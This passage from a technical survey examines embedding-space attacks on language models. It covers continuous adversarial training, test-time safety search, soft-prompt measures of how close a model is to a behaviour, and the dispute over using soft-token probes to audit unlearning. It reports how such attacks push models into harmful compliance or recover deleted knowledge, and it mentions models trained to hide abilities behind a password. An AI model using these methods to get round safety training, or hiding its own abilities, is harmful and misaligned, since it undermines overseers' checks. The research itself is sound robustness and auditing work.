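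The limit on lost accuracy matters because an attack can also damage a model. Without the limit, the full fine-tuning attack that made Qwen3-8B look most harmful cut its exam accuracy from 59% to 18%. A model damaged this much may comply with every request but give few useful answers. Defences can also damage a model. One called TAR lowered Llama 3's worst-case score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's exam accuracy from about 45% to 18% before any attack.

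### Training against continuous perturbations

Embedding attacks take little compute, so they are also useful in training. Adversarial training repeatedly attacks a model and teaches it to withstand the attack. An earlier method, R2D2, did this with token sequences from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which take thousands of model runs to find. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) replaced the token sequences with small changes to the request's embeddings.

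Their method, continuous adversarial training, alternates between two steps. For a harmful request x, it first looks for the perturbation δ that makes a harmful reply h most likely, without moving any embedding by more than a radius ε. It then adjusts the weights to reduce

log p(h | E(x) + δ) − log p(s | E(x) + δ),

where s is a refusal. This makes the harmful reply less likely and the refusal more likely under the perturbation. Training on ordinary conversations at the same time keeps the model from refusing everything. A variant called CAPO does without these conversations and instead penalises departures from the original model.

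Each update in continuous training took 3.2 seconds, compared with 26 minutes for R2D2, and training as a whole needed at least 299 times less computation. It also protected models against text attacks. On the model Zephyr, PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests after continuous training and 40% after R2D2. A version of Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO resisted all three text attacks on all 40 test requests. Fine-tuning in the same way without perturbations did not improve robustness.

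Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under Greedy Coordinate Gradient. They suggest that continuous attacks could make it possible to evaluate robustness with less computation. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation this high would give with only four data points, all of them versions of one small model, Gemma. The correlation is therefore weak support for replacing text tests with embedding tests on models in general.

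Later results show how much the estimated protection depends on the attacks used. *MixAT* (2025) counts a request as broken if at least one of several text attacks succeeds. By this measure, continuous training lowered the share of broken requests from 100% to about 70% for Zephyr and from 90% to 82.5% for Llama 3 8B. The paper's own method, which rewords the harmful request and then perturbs the embeddings of the new wording, lowered Zephyr's rate to 15%.

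Training of this kind also makes models refuse harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered a politer version. The harmful training requests were mostly commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands. Continuous training largely avoided this mistake. However, *MixAT* reports that Zephyr's score on harmless questions that sound dangerous fell from 98.8% to about 50% after continuous training and to 74% after the mixed method.

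Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, measured the trade-off between robustness and usefulness in six models. The win rate in the table is how often a judge preferred a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Greedy Coordinate Gradient success, before → after | Win rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
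| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

Mistral's low success rate after training looks much less impressive beside its win rate of 15.8%.

Fu and Wang also offer a theory of why perturbing embeddings protects against changes to the input. They study a simplified transformer that predicts a number from N worked examples, of which an attacker may shift the last M by up to ρ each. After training with radius ε in the embedding space, the expected error under attack is at most

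O((1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)) + O(1).

The singular values σᵢ describe how strongly the embedding matrix stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. For given singular values, a larger ε lowers the first term, but the second term remains however large ε becomes. This upper bound on the error makes the transfer from embeddings to inputs plausible, but it does not predict how much protection a real model will gain.

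The formula suggests that singular values should be neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on their spread. With the penalty, Vicuna's win rate recovered to 65.1%, but somewhat more attacks on it succeeded. Llama-3.1's win rate fell further, to 29.7%.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, address a different weakness. An adversarially trained model may refuse an elaborate optimised prompt yet answer the same request in the past tense or in another language. They attribute this to the training data, because perturbations cover the region around the requests in the data and a natural rewording may lie outside it. They use a diffusion language model, which can generate a prompt to fit a given reply, to produce varied requests that would naturally lead to harmful replies. Continuous training on these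 requests made models considerably more robust than earlier methods did. A stress test that perturbs a fixed list of requests can also miss natural rewordings.

### Moving embeddings towards safe outputs

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, use the search as a defence while the model is running. They adjust the embeddings of a user's prompt to lower the harm score that OpenAI's moderation service gives the reply. They treat both the model and the service as black boxes, so they estimate the gradient from random changes:

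g = (1/N) Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] Uᵢ.

X contains the prompt's embeddings, Φ(X) is the harm score of the resulting reply, each Uᵢ is a random direction, and μ sets the size of the change. The search gives more weight to directions that raise the score more, then steps the opposite way. It also keeps the embeddings close in direction to the originals.

On 2,000 prompts designed to circumvent safety training, the number of flagged replies fell from 218 to zero for Llama 3.1 8B and also fell to zero for three other models. For Gemma 3 1B, it fell only from 278 to 59. Saglam and Kalogerias suspect that this model had too little safety training to build on. The same moderation service provided the search objective and the final score, and the search stopped once the score was below 0.1. The zeros therefore partly reflect the stopping rule, and only an independent judge could confirm that the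 replies became safer.

In every case, the token nearest to each optimised vector was still the original token, yet the reply changed. Rounding each vector to its nearest token would therefore restore the original prompt, and anyone who inspected only those tokens would see nothing unusual.

When Saglam and Kalogerias reversed the search to increase harm, they got no meaningfully harmful replies. They interpret this as indirect evidence that safety training surrounds a model's normal behaviour with a broad region of refusal. The circuit-breaker case is a reason for caution about that interpretation, because their search took only small steps with a noisy gradient. As they acknowledge, most replies also start with harm scores near zero, so the search has almost no signal to follow. Unconstrained searches with exact gradients have succeeded on many safety-trained models.

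### The dispute over the threat model

People who use a model through a chat window can send only text. Schwinn and Geisler call embedding attacks an unrealistically strong threat model for proprietary systems. A model could fail every embedding attack test and still be hard to misuse through a service that doesn't accept embeddings as input.

The objection does not apply to models with downloadable weights. However, anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which Hossain and colleagues found to be more effective. An embedding test alone may therefore understate what a determined person could do with an open model. Closed systems also face an indirect risk. Schwinn and colleagues report that a model compromised through its embeddings can help create jailbreaks in ordinary language, which people could then try on services that accept only text.

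For closed models, Che and colleagues appeal to a principle of safety engineering: a building should withstand loads several times greater than those expected in use. Text attacks give only a lower limit on how badly a model can behave, because nobody can try every prompt. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Nicholas Carlini's observation that it is unclear how anyone would check whether a model resists all text attacks. A continuous search at least takes less computation. The embedding attack of Che and colleagues took 600 forward and 600 backward passes, while Greedy Coordinate Gradient took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes.

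In principle, embeddings provide a conservative bound. Every text prompt is also a sequence of embeddings, so the worst output that free vectors can produce is at least as bad as the worst that tokens can produce in the same positions. A real search may miss that worst case, and a search confined to a small radius around one text excludes most other prompts. If the search changes only the vectors after the request, the bound also doesn't cover rewordings of the request. In Che and colleagues' experiments, only the attacks that fine-tuned the weights nearly always matched or exceeded text attacks. The embedding attack's results were only correlated with those of text attacks, and the correlation did not clearly hold for the institute's private attack or for refusal.

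The bound is also informative only when a thorough embedding search fails, because a text attack with the same freedom is then unlikely to succeed. If the search succeeds, the model could still resist every text prompt, since the vectors may be ones that no text can produce. Strong searches nearly always succeed, so a pass-or-fail test will rarely distinguish one model from another. Measuring how far a search must move the embeddings before a model complies might distinguish them, but Schwinn and colleagues did not test whether more robust models require larger perturbations.

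## Counting the vectors a behaviour needs

A researcher can also grade models by how many vectors a search needs to succeed. Lester and colleagues noticed in 2021 that larger models reached the same performance with shorter soft prompts. Nordby, who first posted the idea in 2024, turned this observation into a measure of how close a frozen model is to a behaviour. The behaviour is natural to the model if one vector is enough, and distant if it takes many. If no number is enough, it may be impossible to produce the behaviour through the model's inputs.

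### Conditional distance and conditional saturation

Let L(M, D, n) be the loss that a model M reaches on task data D with an optimised prompt of n vectors, and let T be the loss at which the researcher considers the task done. The conditional distance is the smallest number of vectors that reaches this threshold:

C(M, D, T) = min { n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T }.

Many tasks have no obvious threshold. For these, Nordby uses conditional saturation, the length at which one more vector no longer helps:

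S(M, D) = min { n : L(M, D, n) − L(M, D, n + 1) ≤ ε },

where ε is the smallest improvement that counts as meaningful. (The paper prints the two losses in the opposite order, but then any fall in loss, however large, would satisfy the condition.)

Suppose that a search gives these losses:

| Number of vectors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.00 | 1.80 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
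| Gain from one more vector | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.01 | |

With T = 1.2, the conditional distance is 2. With ε = 0.05, the conditional saturation is 3, because the fourth vector lowers the loss by only 0.04. With T = 0.5, none of these lengths is enough. Saturation depends only on the differences between losses, so a model whose loss stalled at 8.00 instead of 0.80 could have the same S.

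### Experiments on small models

Nordby ran the experiments on one graphics card. Most used open Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million weights, and one used TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion. The searches ran for between 512 and 4,096 steps, and the losses were measured on data not used in the search. The table shows results for the largest model on each task.

| Task | Model | No vectors | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
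|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Pythia-410M | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Repeating one token | Pythia-410M | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeating nine tokens | Pythia-410M | 15.46 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
| Skipping eight tokens | Pythia-410M | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Web text | TinyLlama, chat version | 2.3342 | 2.3535 | 2.3071 | 2.2958 | 2.2935 |
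| Web text | TinyLlama, original | 2.3097 | 2.3423 | 2.2916 | 2.2863 | 2.2848 |
| Pathfinding | Pythia-410M | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Chess | Pythia-160M | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

Ordinary text prediction was the baseline. Nordby expected no gain, because training had already optimised the models for this task, and found none on the text collection used to train Pythia. A clear gain would have been a warning sign that a model might be predicting text less well than it could.

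In the repetition task, the prompt had to make a model repeat a fixed string after any text. Four vectors were enough for a one-token string in all three models, while a nine-token string needed 64. A five-token string should have fallen in between, but with 16 vectors Pythia-410M had a loss of 1.40 on it, much worse than the 0.557 for nine tokens. Nordby attributes this to unstable training. Because the preceding text does not contain the string, the vectors have to supply it, so the task measures injection as well as the model's readiness to repeat. A single vector can inject hundreds of tokens into Llama-3.1-8B, so the need for 64 vectors probably reflects small models and short searches more than the amount of information in nine tokens.

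The skipping task required a model to predict the token eight steps ahead instead of the next one. Pythia-410M got most of its improvement from a single vector, but its final loss was still poor, at 7.10. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, and the model without a prompt did worse because it confidently predicted the token for the wrong position. Nordby saw no pattern in the sampled predictions and suspects that the prompt only pushed the model towards common tokens. Improvement can therefore saturate early either because a behaviour is easy to elicit or because the prompt cannot elicit it.

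As a stand-in for a jailbreak, the TinyLlama experiment tested whether a prompt could turn the chat version back into a plain predictor of web text. With 64 vectors, the chat version's loss fell from 2.3342 to 2.2935, lower than the original model's loss without a prompt. But the original model also improved by 0.025 with 64 vectors, presumably because the prompt adapted it to this collection of text. The chat version improved by 0.041, so only about 0.016 of its gain came from undoing the chat training, which is nearly two-thirds of the initial gap between the models.

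In sample outputs, the prompted chat model still tended to write dialogues but was more willing to behave questionably as the assistant. Nordby sees the experiment as evidence that fine-tuning is often shallow. But web text contains few dialogues, so a small change in average loss on it is weak evidence about how easily a prompt would remove refusals.

This experiment also shows a flaw in the saturation formula. One vector raised the chat version's loss to 2.3535. If n can be zero, the first gain is negative and S is 0, even though four vectors gave an improvement.

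### Conditional soft prompts

For pathfinding and chess, Nordby replaced fixed vectors with conditional soft prompts, in which a separate small network computes each prompt vector from numbers describing the desired output. Each network has a hidden layer of 128 units and outputs a vector the same size as a token embedding. The search trains these networks and leaves the language model frozen. In chess, the numbers are the two players' ratings, so a researcher can ask for strong or weak play without a new search. The approach borrows from decision transformers, which turn reinforcement learning into ordinary prediction by giving a model the desired result as part of its input.

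The networks complicate the count because each has roughly 129d trainable numbers in place of d, where d is the number of entries in an embedding. The language model still receives only d numbers per vector, and the players' ratings contain no information about the position on the board, so the networks could not compute the moves themselves. If the conditions were more informative, the networks could do part of the task, and the vector count would understate how much help the language model received.

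The pathfinding task shows a model an 8×8 grid with obstacles and requires a list of moves from A to B. The conditions specify how many moves to waste and how many invalid ones to include. Pythia-410M with 64 vectors solved one sample board perfectly and wrongly called another unsolvable. The published losses give a rough conditional distance for each model, if the untested lengths follow the trend:

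| Threshold T | Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5–16 vectors | 2–4 | 2–4 |
| 0.65 | 17–64 | 5–16 | 2–4 |
| 0.60 | Not reached | 5–16 | 5–16 |

The two larger models look equally close to the task at two of the thresholds but not at the third. At a threshold of 0.60, Pythia-160M also passes with 16 vectors but fails with 64.

Chess needed by far the longest prompts. Pythia-70M levelled off at about 512 vectors, with a loss of 0.994, and Pythia-160M was still improving slightly at 1,024, where its loss was 0.910. Even so, the larger model struggled to produce valid moves. Nordby concludes that these models may have no significant chess ability, only components that a long prompt can repurpose to capture surface features such as the notation. Alternatively, they may have some chess ability that this notation doesn't elicit.

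### Hidden abilities, long prompts and failed searches

Nordby argues that a model cannot hide an ability from the kind of optimiser that built it, but training adjusted all the weights, whereas the search adjusts only a few input vectors. Even if gradients built an ability through the weights, following them from an arbitrary starting vector may not lead to an input that activates it. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the input contained a password. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning brought out the ability in their most resistant models. They used text prompts, so an embedding search might have done better, but an ability that fine-tuning can bring out is clearly not always easy to reach through the input. Nordby allows that a model that could resist its own training might also resist a soft-prompt search, but doubts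 that current architectures could do this.

The claim that more vectors mean a less natural behaviour depends on each search finding the best prompt of its length. The pathfinding results contradict this, because 16 vectors beat 64 in the two larger models. Nordby thinks overfitting is unlikely and suspects that the searches stopped too early, since most of the larger models' losses were still falling. Longer prompts can take more steps to converge, so giving every length the same number of steps puts them at a disadvantage. Nordby also warns that a search's result can depend on where it started and the route it took (path dependence). Settings such as the learning rate may need separate tuning for each task and length, but limited computing power allowed little of this.

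Even a perfect search would measure the model's distance from the whole target, including its format. A model that knew chess well but had rarely seen this notation would appear farther from chess than it was.

Nordby accepts that a failed search does not prove that an ability is absent. A long prompt works only if the model can attend accurately to all its vectors, and it is often unclear how much a prompt could still improve. Research on steering a model's internal activations shows how much a negative result can depend on the method. Hofstätter and colleagues found that steering failed to bring out hidden abilities, but *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that a different steering method did as well as fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models.

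### Why vectors are not bits

Nordby treats the number of vectors as a measure of the information that a prompt must supply, but it is a poor measure of information in bits. A vector can hold tens of thousands of bits, of which a model can use a few thousand. A behaviour may need only a few bits, so two behaviours that take one vector each could differ a thousandfold in the information they require. Larger models also tend to have wider embeddings, so they may need fewer vectors partly because each vector contains more numbers.

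The count also depends on the training signal, as Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) show for changes to a model's weights in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained only 13 numbers, which control the size of fixed changes to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised accuracy on school-level maths problems from 76% to 91%. Supervised training on example solutions reached only 83% with the same 13 numbers, and 84% with 120. They argue that supervised training makes a model absorb every detail of the examples, relevant or not, while a reward depends only on what matters for the answer. Nordby's loss is also supervised, so some of the vectors it requires may encode irrelevant details of the text.

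Differences between models are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama models for the same performance. They think Qwen may have seen similar problems during its original training, in which case its lower count would reflect familiarity with the task. The cause could instead be a detail of its architecture. The number format also matters, because 32-bit values worked better than 16-bit values even when the total number of bytes was the same.

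### Eliciting and teaching, measured in bits

The formal distinction between eliciting and teaching also started from a count, in this case of trained weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., 2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap takes thousands or tens of thousands of weights. The paper presents this relationship as a potential way to tell elicitation from teaching.

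Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, then defined a measure in bits. Imagine that Alice wants to send Bob the correct answers to n training examples. Both have the questions and identical copies of a model. An answer to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits to send. After each answer, both copies train on it in the same way. The excess description length, or EDL, is the total cost of sending the answers minus what the finished model would need for n new examples:

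EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ\*).

Here θᵢ₋₁ is the model's parameters just before example i, ℓ is the loss on answer yᵢ to question xᵢ, θ\* is the parameters at the end of training, and L_test is the average loss on an answer to a new question. The difference is the amount of useful information the model has learned from the examples.

Suppose two models start equally badly, at 3 bits per answer, and both need 0.5 bits per new answer after several passes over four examples.

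| Model | Cost of each answer at first sight (bits) | Total | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already has the ability | 3.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 4.6 | 4.6 − 4 × 0.5 = 2.6 |
| Has to learn it | 3.0, 2.5, 1.8, 1.1 | 8.4 | 8.4 − 4 × 0.5 = 6.4 |

Their performance before and after training is identical, but the first model needed only one example to identify the task.

In *Bits That Count* (2026), Donoway and colleagues look at how EDL per example changes in real training as the dataset grows. It falls steadily when training elicits an ability, but may rise at first when training teaches one, because a model may have to see many parts of a skill before it can generalise. If the answers are random, EDL is close to zero even when the model memorises them, since memorising does not help with new questions. In one experiment, they first taught models multiplication in a different notation. Training on the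 later task then looked like elicitation and required 10 to 100 times less information. The paper reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance.

A new answer format can also distort EDL, because models learn formats quickly and early. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. Nordby's chess loss has this problem because it combines the notation with the choice of moves.

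### Comparing two models fairly

EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as the model and the task. A fair comparison of two models must therefore use the same algorithm, train on the same examples in the same order or average over several orders, and test both models on new examples of the same kind. In principle, the trainable parameters could be the entries of a soft prompt. But Donoway and colleagues developed the measure for fine-tuning, and the patterns that separate elicitation from teaching may look different when only the input can change.

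Comparing two models by conditional distance has stricter requirements. The two models should have embeddings of the same width and split text into the same tokens, because a loss per token means something different when the tokens are longer. The researcher has to tune the search for each model, repeat it from several starting points until it converges, and test every length near the threshold. A fixed threshold also favours whichever model is better at the task overall. Kane and colleagues deal with a similar problem in limited-parameter finetuning by dividing each model's score by the score it reaches without the limit on trainable weights.

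Among Nordby's experiments, the TinyLlama comparison comes closest to meeting these conditions, since the two versions share an architecture and a vocabulary. A model before and after unlearning also shares both, so unlearned models are a natural place to apply the count.

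## Audits of unlearning and their control experiments

Companies have legal as well as safety reasons to make a model forget. European data protection law lets people demand that a company erase their personal data, which a model may have memorised. Retraining the model from scratch without the data would remove it, but this is too expensive for large models. The survey *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines unlearning as changing the existing model so that its outputs come as close as possible to those of a retrained one. It distinguishes methods that aim to remove knowledge from methods that only keep it out of the answers. Gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the unwanted text less probable, is an example of the first kind, and training a model to reply "I don't know" is an example of the second.

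An unlearning method meant to remove knowledge from a model may only suppress it, and the model's ordinary answers can look the same in both cases. Optimised probes seemed to offer a way to distinguish the two. The argument was that if a search over input vectors recovers a deleted answer, the model must have retained it.

### Bringing back deleted answers

Schwinn and colleagues first tried this on a version of Llama 2 that Eldan and Russinovich had trained in 2023 to forget Harry Potter. They wrote 55 questions with short answers, such as the name of Harry's godfather. Each search ran for 100 steps, and its target was an affirmative opening that did not reveal the answer. The model answered the question after every step. The cumulative success rate was the share of questions for which the right keyword appeared in at least one of these answers.

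| Model and method | Questions solved |
|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, one answer | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, individual probes | 20.0% |
| Unlearned model, universal probe | 25.5% |
| Unlearned model, universal probe, also reading out earlier layers | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, 100 random samples without a probe | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, probe and random sampling combined | 38.2% |

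The probe results are the best for each method. In each case a single vector did at least as well as five, and better than twenty. Reading out earlier layers means converting their vectors into words as if the model ended there, which gives many more chances to find the answer to each question.

The most awkward result for the method came from plain sampling, with no optimisation. Schwinn and colleagues asked each question 100 times, drawing each token from the ten most likely and flattening the probabilities to get more varied answers. This solved 27.8% of the questions, slightly more than the best probe read at the final layer. They had picked the degree of flattening that worked best on these same questions, but sampling without flattening still solved 23.6%.

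A probe did make correct answers more frequent. After it triggered its target opening, 9.7% of answers were right, compared with 3.6% of sampled answers. If every question had the same 3.6% chance per sample, 100 samples would solve 97% of the questions. They actually solved only 27.8%, so the right answers must have come from a minority of questions that the model answered correctly fairly often.

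The comparison with the original model is also uneven, because that model had only one attempt per question. Its cumulative rate could be much higher than 34.5%, so a score of 30.9% doesn't mean that nearly everything survived the unlearning. Some individual answers are still persuasive evidence that knowledge survived. When asked for the name of Hagrid's giant spider, the unlearned model output "Sprinkles", but with a probe it eventually produced "Aragog", which is hard to guess. A universal probe optimised on a quarter of the questions also solved 28.6% of the others, whose answers the probe cannot have stored.

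The second test used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors and then make it forget some of them. Schwinn and colleagues unlearned 1% of the data and always used the target "Sure, the answer is". They scored the replies with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a reply shares with the reference answer. Replies to ordinary questions scored 0.28 or 0.26, depending on the unlearning method, and probes raised the scores to between 0.49 and 0.54.

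Word overlap is a loose measure of knowledge. In TOFU, the father of the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is a florist. A model that wrote "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's father was a barber" would match six of the seven words in the correct sentence but get the occupation wrong. Part of the rise could therefore come from replies that were longer or closer to the topic. Schwinn and colleagues did not check whether an agreeable opening makes a model invent more, or run the search on a Llama 2 that had never seen the invented authors.

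### The rebuttal by Chen and colleagues

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) did include such a model in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They count the vectors needed to produce the answers, much as conditional distance does. Unlearning passes the audit if more vectors are needed afterwards than before.

One audit trained Llama 2 (7 billion weights) and Llama 3 (8 billion weights) on the TOFU dataset, then applied seven methods meant to make them forget a tenth of it. Each search added vectors after the question and optimised them for up to 3,000 steps to make the model produce the complete answer. If a search failed, the audit doubled the number of vectors, up to 16. It repeated the experiment five times.

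| Model | Average vectors needed, Llama 2 | Average vectors needed, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned: refusal training | 3.40 | 3.33 |
| Unlearned: gradient ascent | 3.34 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned: gradient difference (gradient ascent plus ordinary training on facts to keep) | 3.06 | 3.11 |
| Unlearned: distillation (gradient ascent plus a penalty for drifting from the earlier model on facts to keep) | 3.08 | 3.12 |
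| Unlearned: negative preference optimisation, or NPO (a gentler relative of gradient ascent) | 3.11 | 3.12 |
| Unlearned: NPO with gradient difference | 3.15 | 3.16 |
| Unlearned: NPO with distillation | 3.23 | 3.24 |

No two versions of the same model differed significantly. The lowest p-value was 0.509, from comparing the refusal-trained Llama 2 model with the one that retained the facts.

That statistical result is only weak evidence that the models do not differ. The counts varied widely, with standard deviations between 3.1 and 4.0. Given that spread, a p-value of 0.509 for a gap of 0.45 vectors implies only about 47 observations per model, and a gap would have to exceed about 1.3 vectors to be significant in a sample that small. The counts also depended on the length of the search. When Chen and colleagues allowed 10,000 steps, one or two vectors were enough for every answer. A finer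 measure, such as the loss after a fixed number of steps, might still distinguish the models.

The more damaging finding, which does not depend on a significance test, is that models never trained on the invented authors also produced the right answers. A right answer in this design is therefore not evidence of memorisation.

Chen and colleagues found the same on Harry Potter, where the unlearned Llama 2 needed an average of between 4.1 and 6.5 vectors, depending on the prompt format, and an ordinary Llama 3 needed 5.6. Three prompts that took 16 vectors each raised the averages considerably. Without them, the average in the chat format falls from 4.12 to 1.61. In that format, though, they didn't need to search at all, because the model revealed everything it had supposedly forgotten when they reworded the questions by hand.

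To rule out memory altogether, they next optimised vectors to produce random strings, with each character drawn uniformly from 94 keyboard symbols. One vector was enough for 150 characters, and ten vectors for more than 400. In bits, the first result comes to

150 × log₂ 94 ≈ 150 × 6.55 ≈ 983.

Some searches stalled, but no string needed more than ten restarts. The 400 characters come to about 2,620 bits. Picking one profession from a list of a thousand takes 10 bits, and the cramming experiments recovered several thousand bits from one vector.

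Chen and colleagues also tested whether the vectors themselves reveal a model's training history. They trained a classifier to distinguish single vectors optimised on a model never trained on TOFU from those optimised on a model trained on it. The classifier fit its training examples but did not clearly assign vectors from unlearned models to either class.

The first version of the paper calls soft prompts "an inadequate tool for auditing unlearning". The published abstract restricts the result to "a strong auditor setting" and concludes that soft prompts must be used carefully.

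### Targets with and without the answer

A strong auditor, in this sense, already knows the answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search requires it. Schwinn and colleagues kept it out of the target, so the two teams were solving different problems. Write q for the question, a for the answer, s for an opening such as "Sure, the answer is", and P for the vectors:

- Chen and colleagues minimise −log p(a | q, P).
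- Schwinn and colleagues minimise −log p(s | q, P), and then look for a in what the model writes next.

In the first case, the gradient carries a into P at every step. In the second, P depends only on the model M, the question, the opening and the random choices of the search. An output computed from these cannot contain more information about the answer than they do:

I(a; output) ≤ I(a; M, q, s),

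where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the answer is a random code that appears in neither the question nor the opening, and the model never saw it in training, the right-hand side is zero and the model can be right only by luck. A success rate above luck then has to come from the model's memory.

So the rebuttal refutes the broad claim that any answer an optimised probe can produce was in the model beforehand, but not the narrower claim about Harry Potter. The random strings do not bear on the narrower claim, because Chen and colleagues optimised for the strings themselves.

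Even with the answer-free design, a model that never saw the facts will guess some of them correctly, because real answers are seldom random codes. An author's name and birthplace hint at the language of the books, and an opening like "Yes, the dog's name is" indicates what kind of word should follow. A probe that makes the model more likely to answer will also increase the number of correct guesses. Scoring can leak information too, because accepting the best of 100 answers can contribute up to log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits per question. That is too little to produce "Aragog" from nothing, but enough for a question with eight possible answers.

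Running the answer-free search of Schwinn and colleagues on the never-exposed models of Chen and colleagues would settle the TOFU half of the dispute. This would take little new work, because both teams used Llama 2 and the same benchmark. A similar experiment for Harry Potter would be much harder, because any large collection of web text is full of text from the books.

### Controls for an elicitation claim

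The most important control is a model that was never exposed to the deleted facts, because it gives the guess rate, which is how often a model answers correctly without having learned them. *Nullify* (2026) tested such a model, retrained without the deleted facts, on about 11,200 text prompts of six kinds. It still gave the right answer 9.5% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 4.2% when the prompt contained part of the answer to 21% for multiple-choice and fill-in-the-gap questions, so a single guess rate can't be used for every test.

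With success rates for the original model (o), the unlearned model (u) and the never-exposed model (n), a rough estimate of the share of knowledge that survived is

(u − n) / (o − n).

On plain questions in *Nullify*, o, u and n were 97.5%, 25.3% and 8.5%, so about 19% of the knowledge survived unlearning. Without the third model, an auditor might have reported 26%. The formula can't be applied to the Harry Potter questions because n is unknown, and because o comes from a single attempt while u comes from a hundred.

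The sampling baseline controls for the number of attempts. If a fact has eight equally likely values, as with blood types, 100 blind guesses will almost certainly include the right one. But a six-character Canadian postcode of alternating letters and digits has 26³ × 10³ ≈ 17.6 million possible values, so 100 guesses hardly help. An auditor should therefore give plain sampling as many attempts as the search had, and credit the probe only with its improvement over this baseline.

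Testing a universal probe on held-out questions guards against the possibility that it simply stores answers. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, illustrate this concern with an earlier audit that placed 100 optimised tokens in front of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and reached about 55% accuracy. They estimate that specifying enough correct answers for that accuracy takes around 1,430 bits, and 100 tokens hold about 1,500. But the audit used fewer than ten questions to optimise the tokens, so the tokens could not have directly stored the answers to the other 1,290 or so.

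Feng and colleagues then trained a small Llama model until it had memorised the test, optimised a prefix on that model using seven questions, and moved the prefix to the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, which they take as proof that prompts can inject knowledge. But the prefix could have just made the model better at picking letters. Repeating the experiment with a model that had memorised wrong answers would distinguish the two explanations.

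Holding out questions is not enough if the answers share a pattern. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors, and it improved significantly on questions about the rest. Facts about one invented person should reveal nothing about another, so the benchmark must contain learnable regularities. A universal probe could learn them too, and running the same probe on a model never exposed to the benchmark would show whether it had.

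Random targets are the natural control for an auditor who does aim at the full answer. The random strings of Chen and colleagues show that a search can produce anything, but false answers of the same type would be a closer comparison. For the florist, the auditor would also optimise towards "barber", "judge" and seventeen other professions and compare the losses. If the model retains no information about the answer and all twenty are equally plausible, the true one will have the lowest loss one time in twenty. If the true answer consistently had the lowest loss over many questions, that would be evidence of memory, even if the searches for false answers also succeeded. Some professions are more common than others, so here too the auditor needs the ranking from a model that was never exposed to the facts.

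Repeating the search from different starting points protects against wrongly concluding that a model has forgotten something when the search only got stuck. Each new start also counts as another attempt, so the sampling baseline needs the same number of attempts.

The two main studies each have what the other lacks:

| Control | Schwinn and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Never-exposed model | No | Yes, for TOFU |
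| Random targets | No | Yes, random characters |
| Answer-free target | Yes | No |
| Held-out questions | Yes | No |
| Repeated starts | Compared several, then used one | Yes |
| Sampling baseline | Yes, for Harry Potter | No |

### Audits by other means

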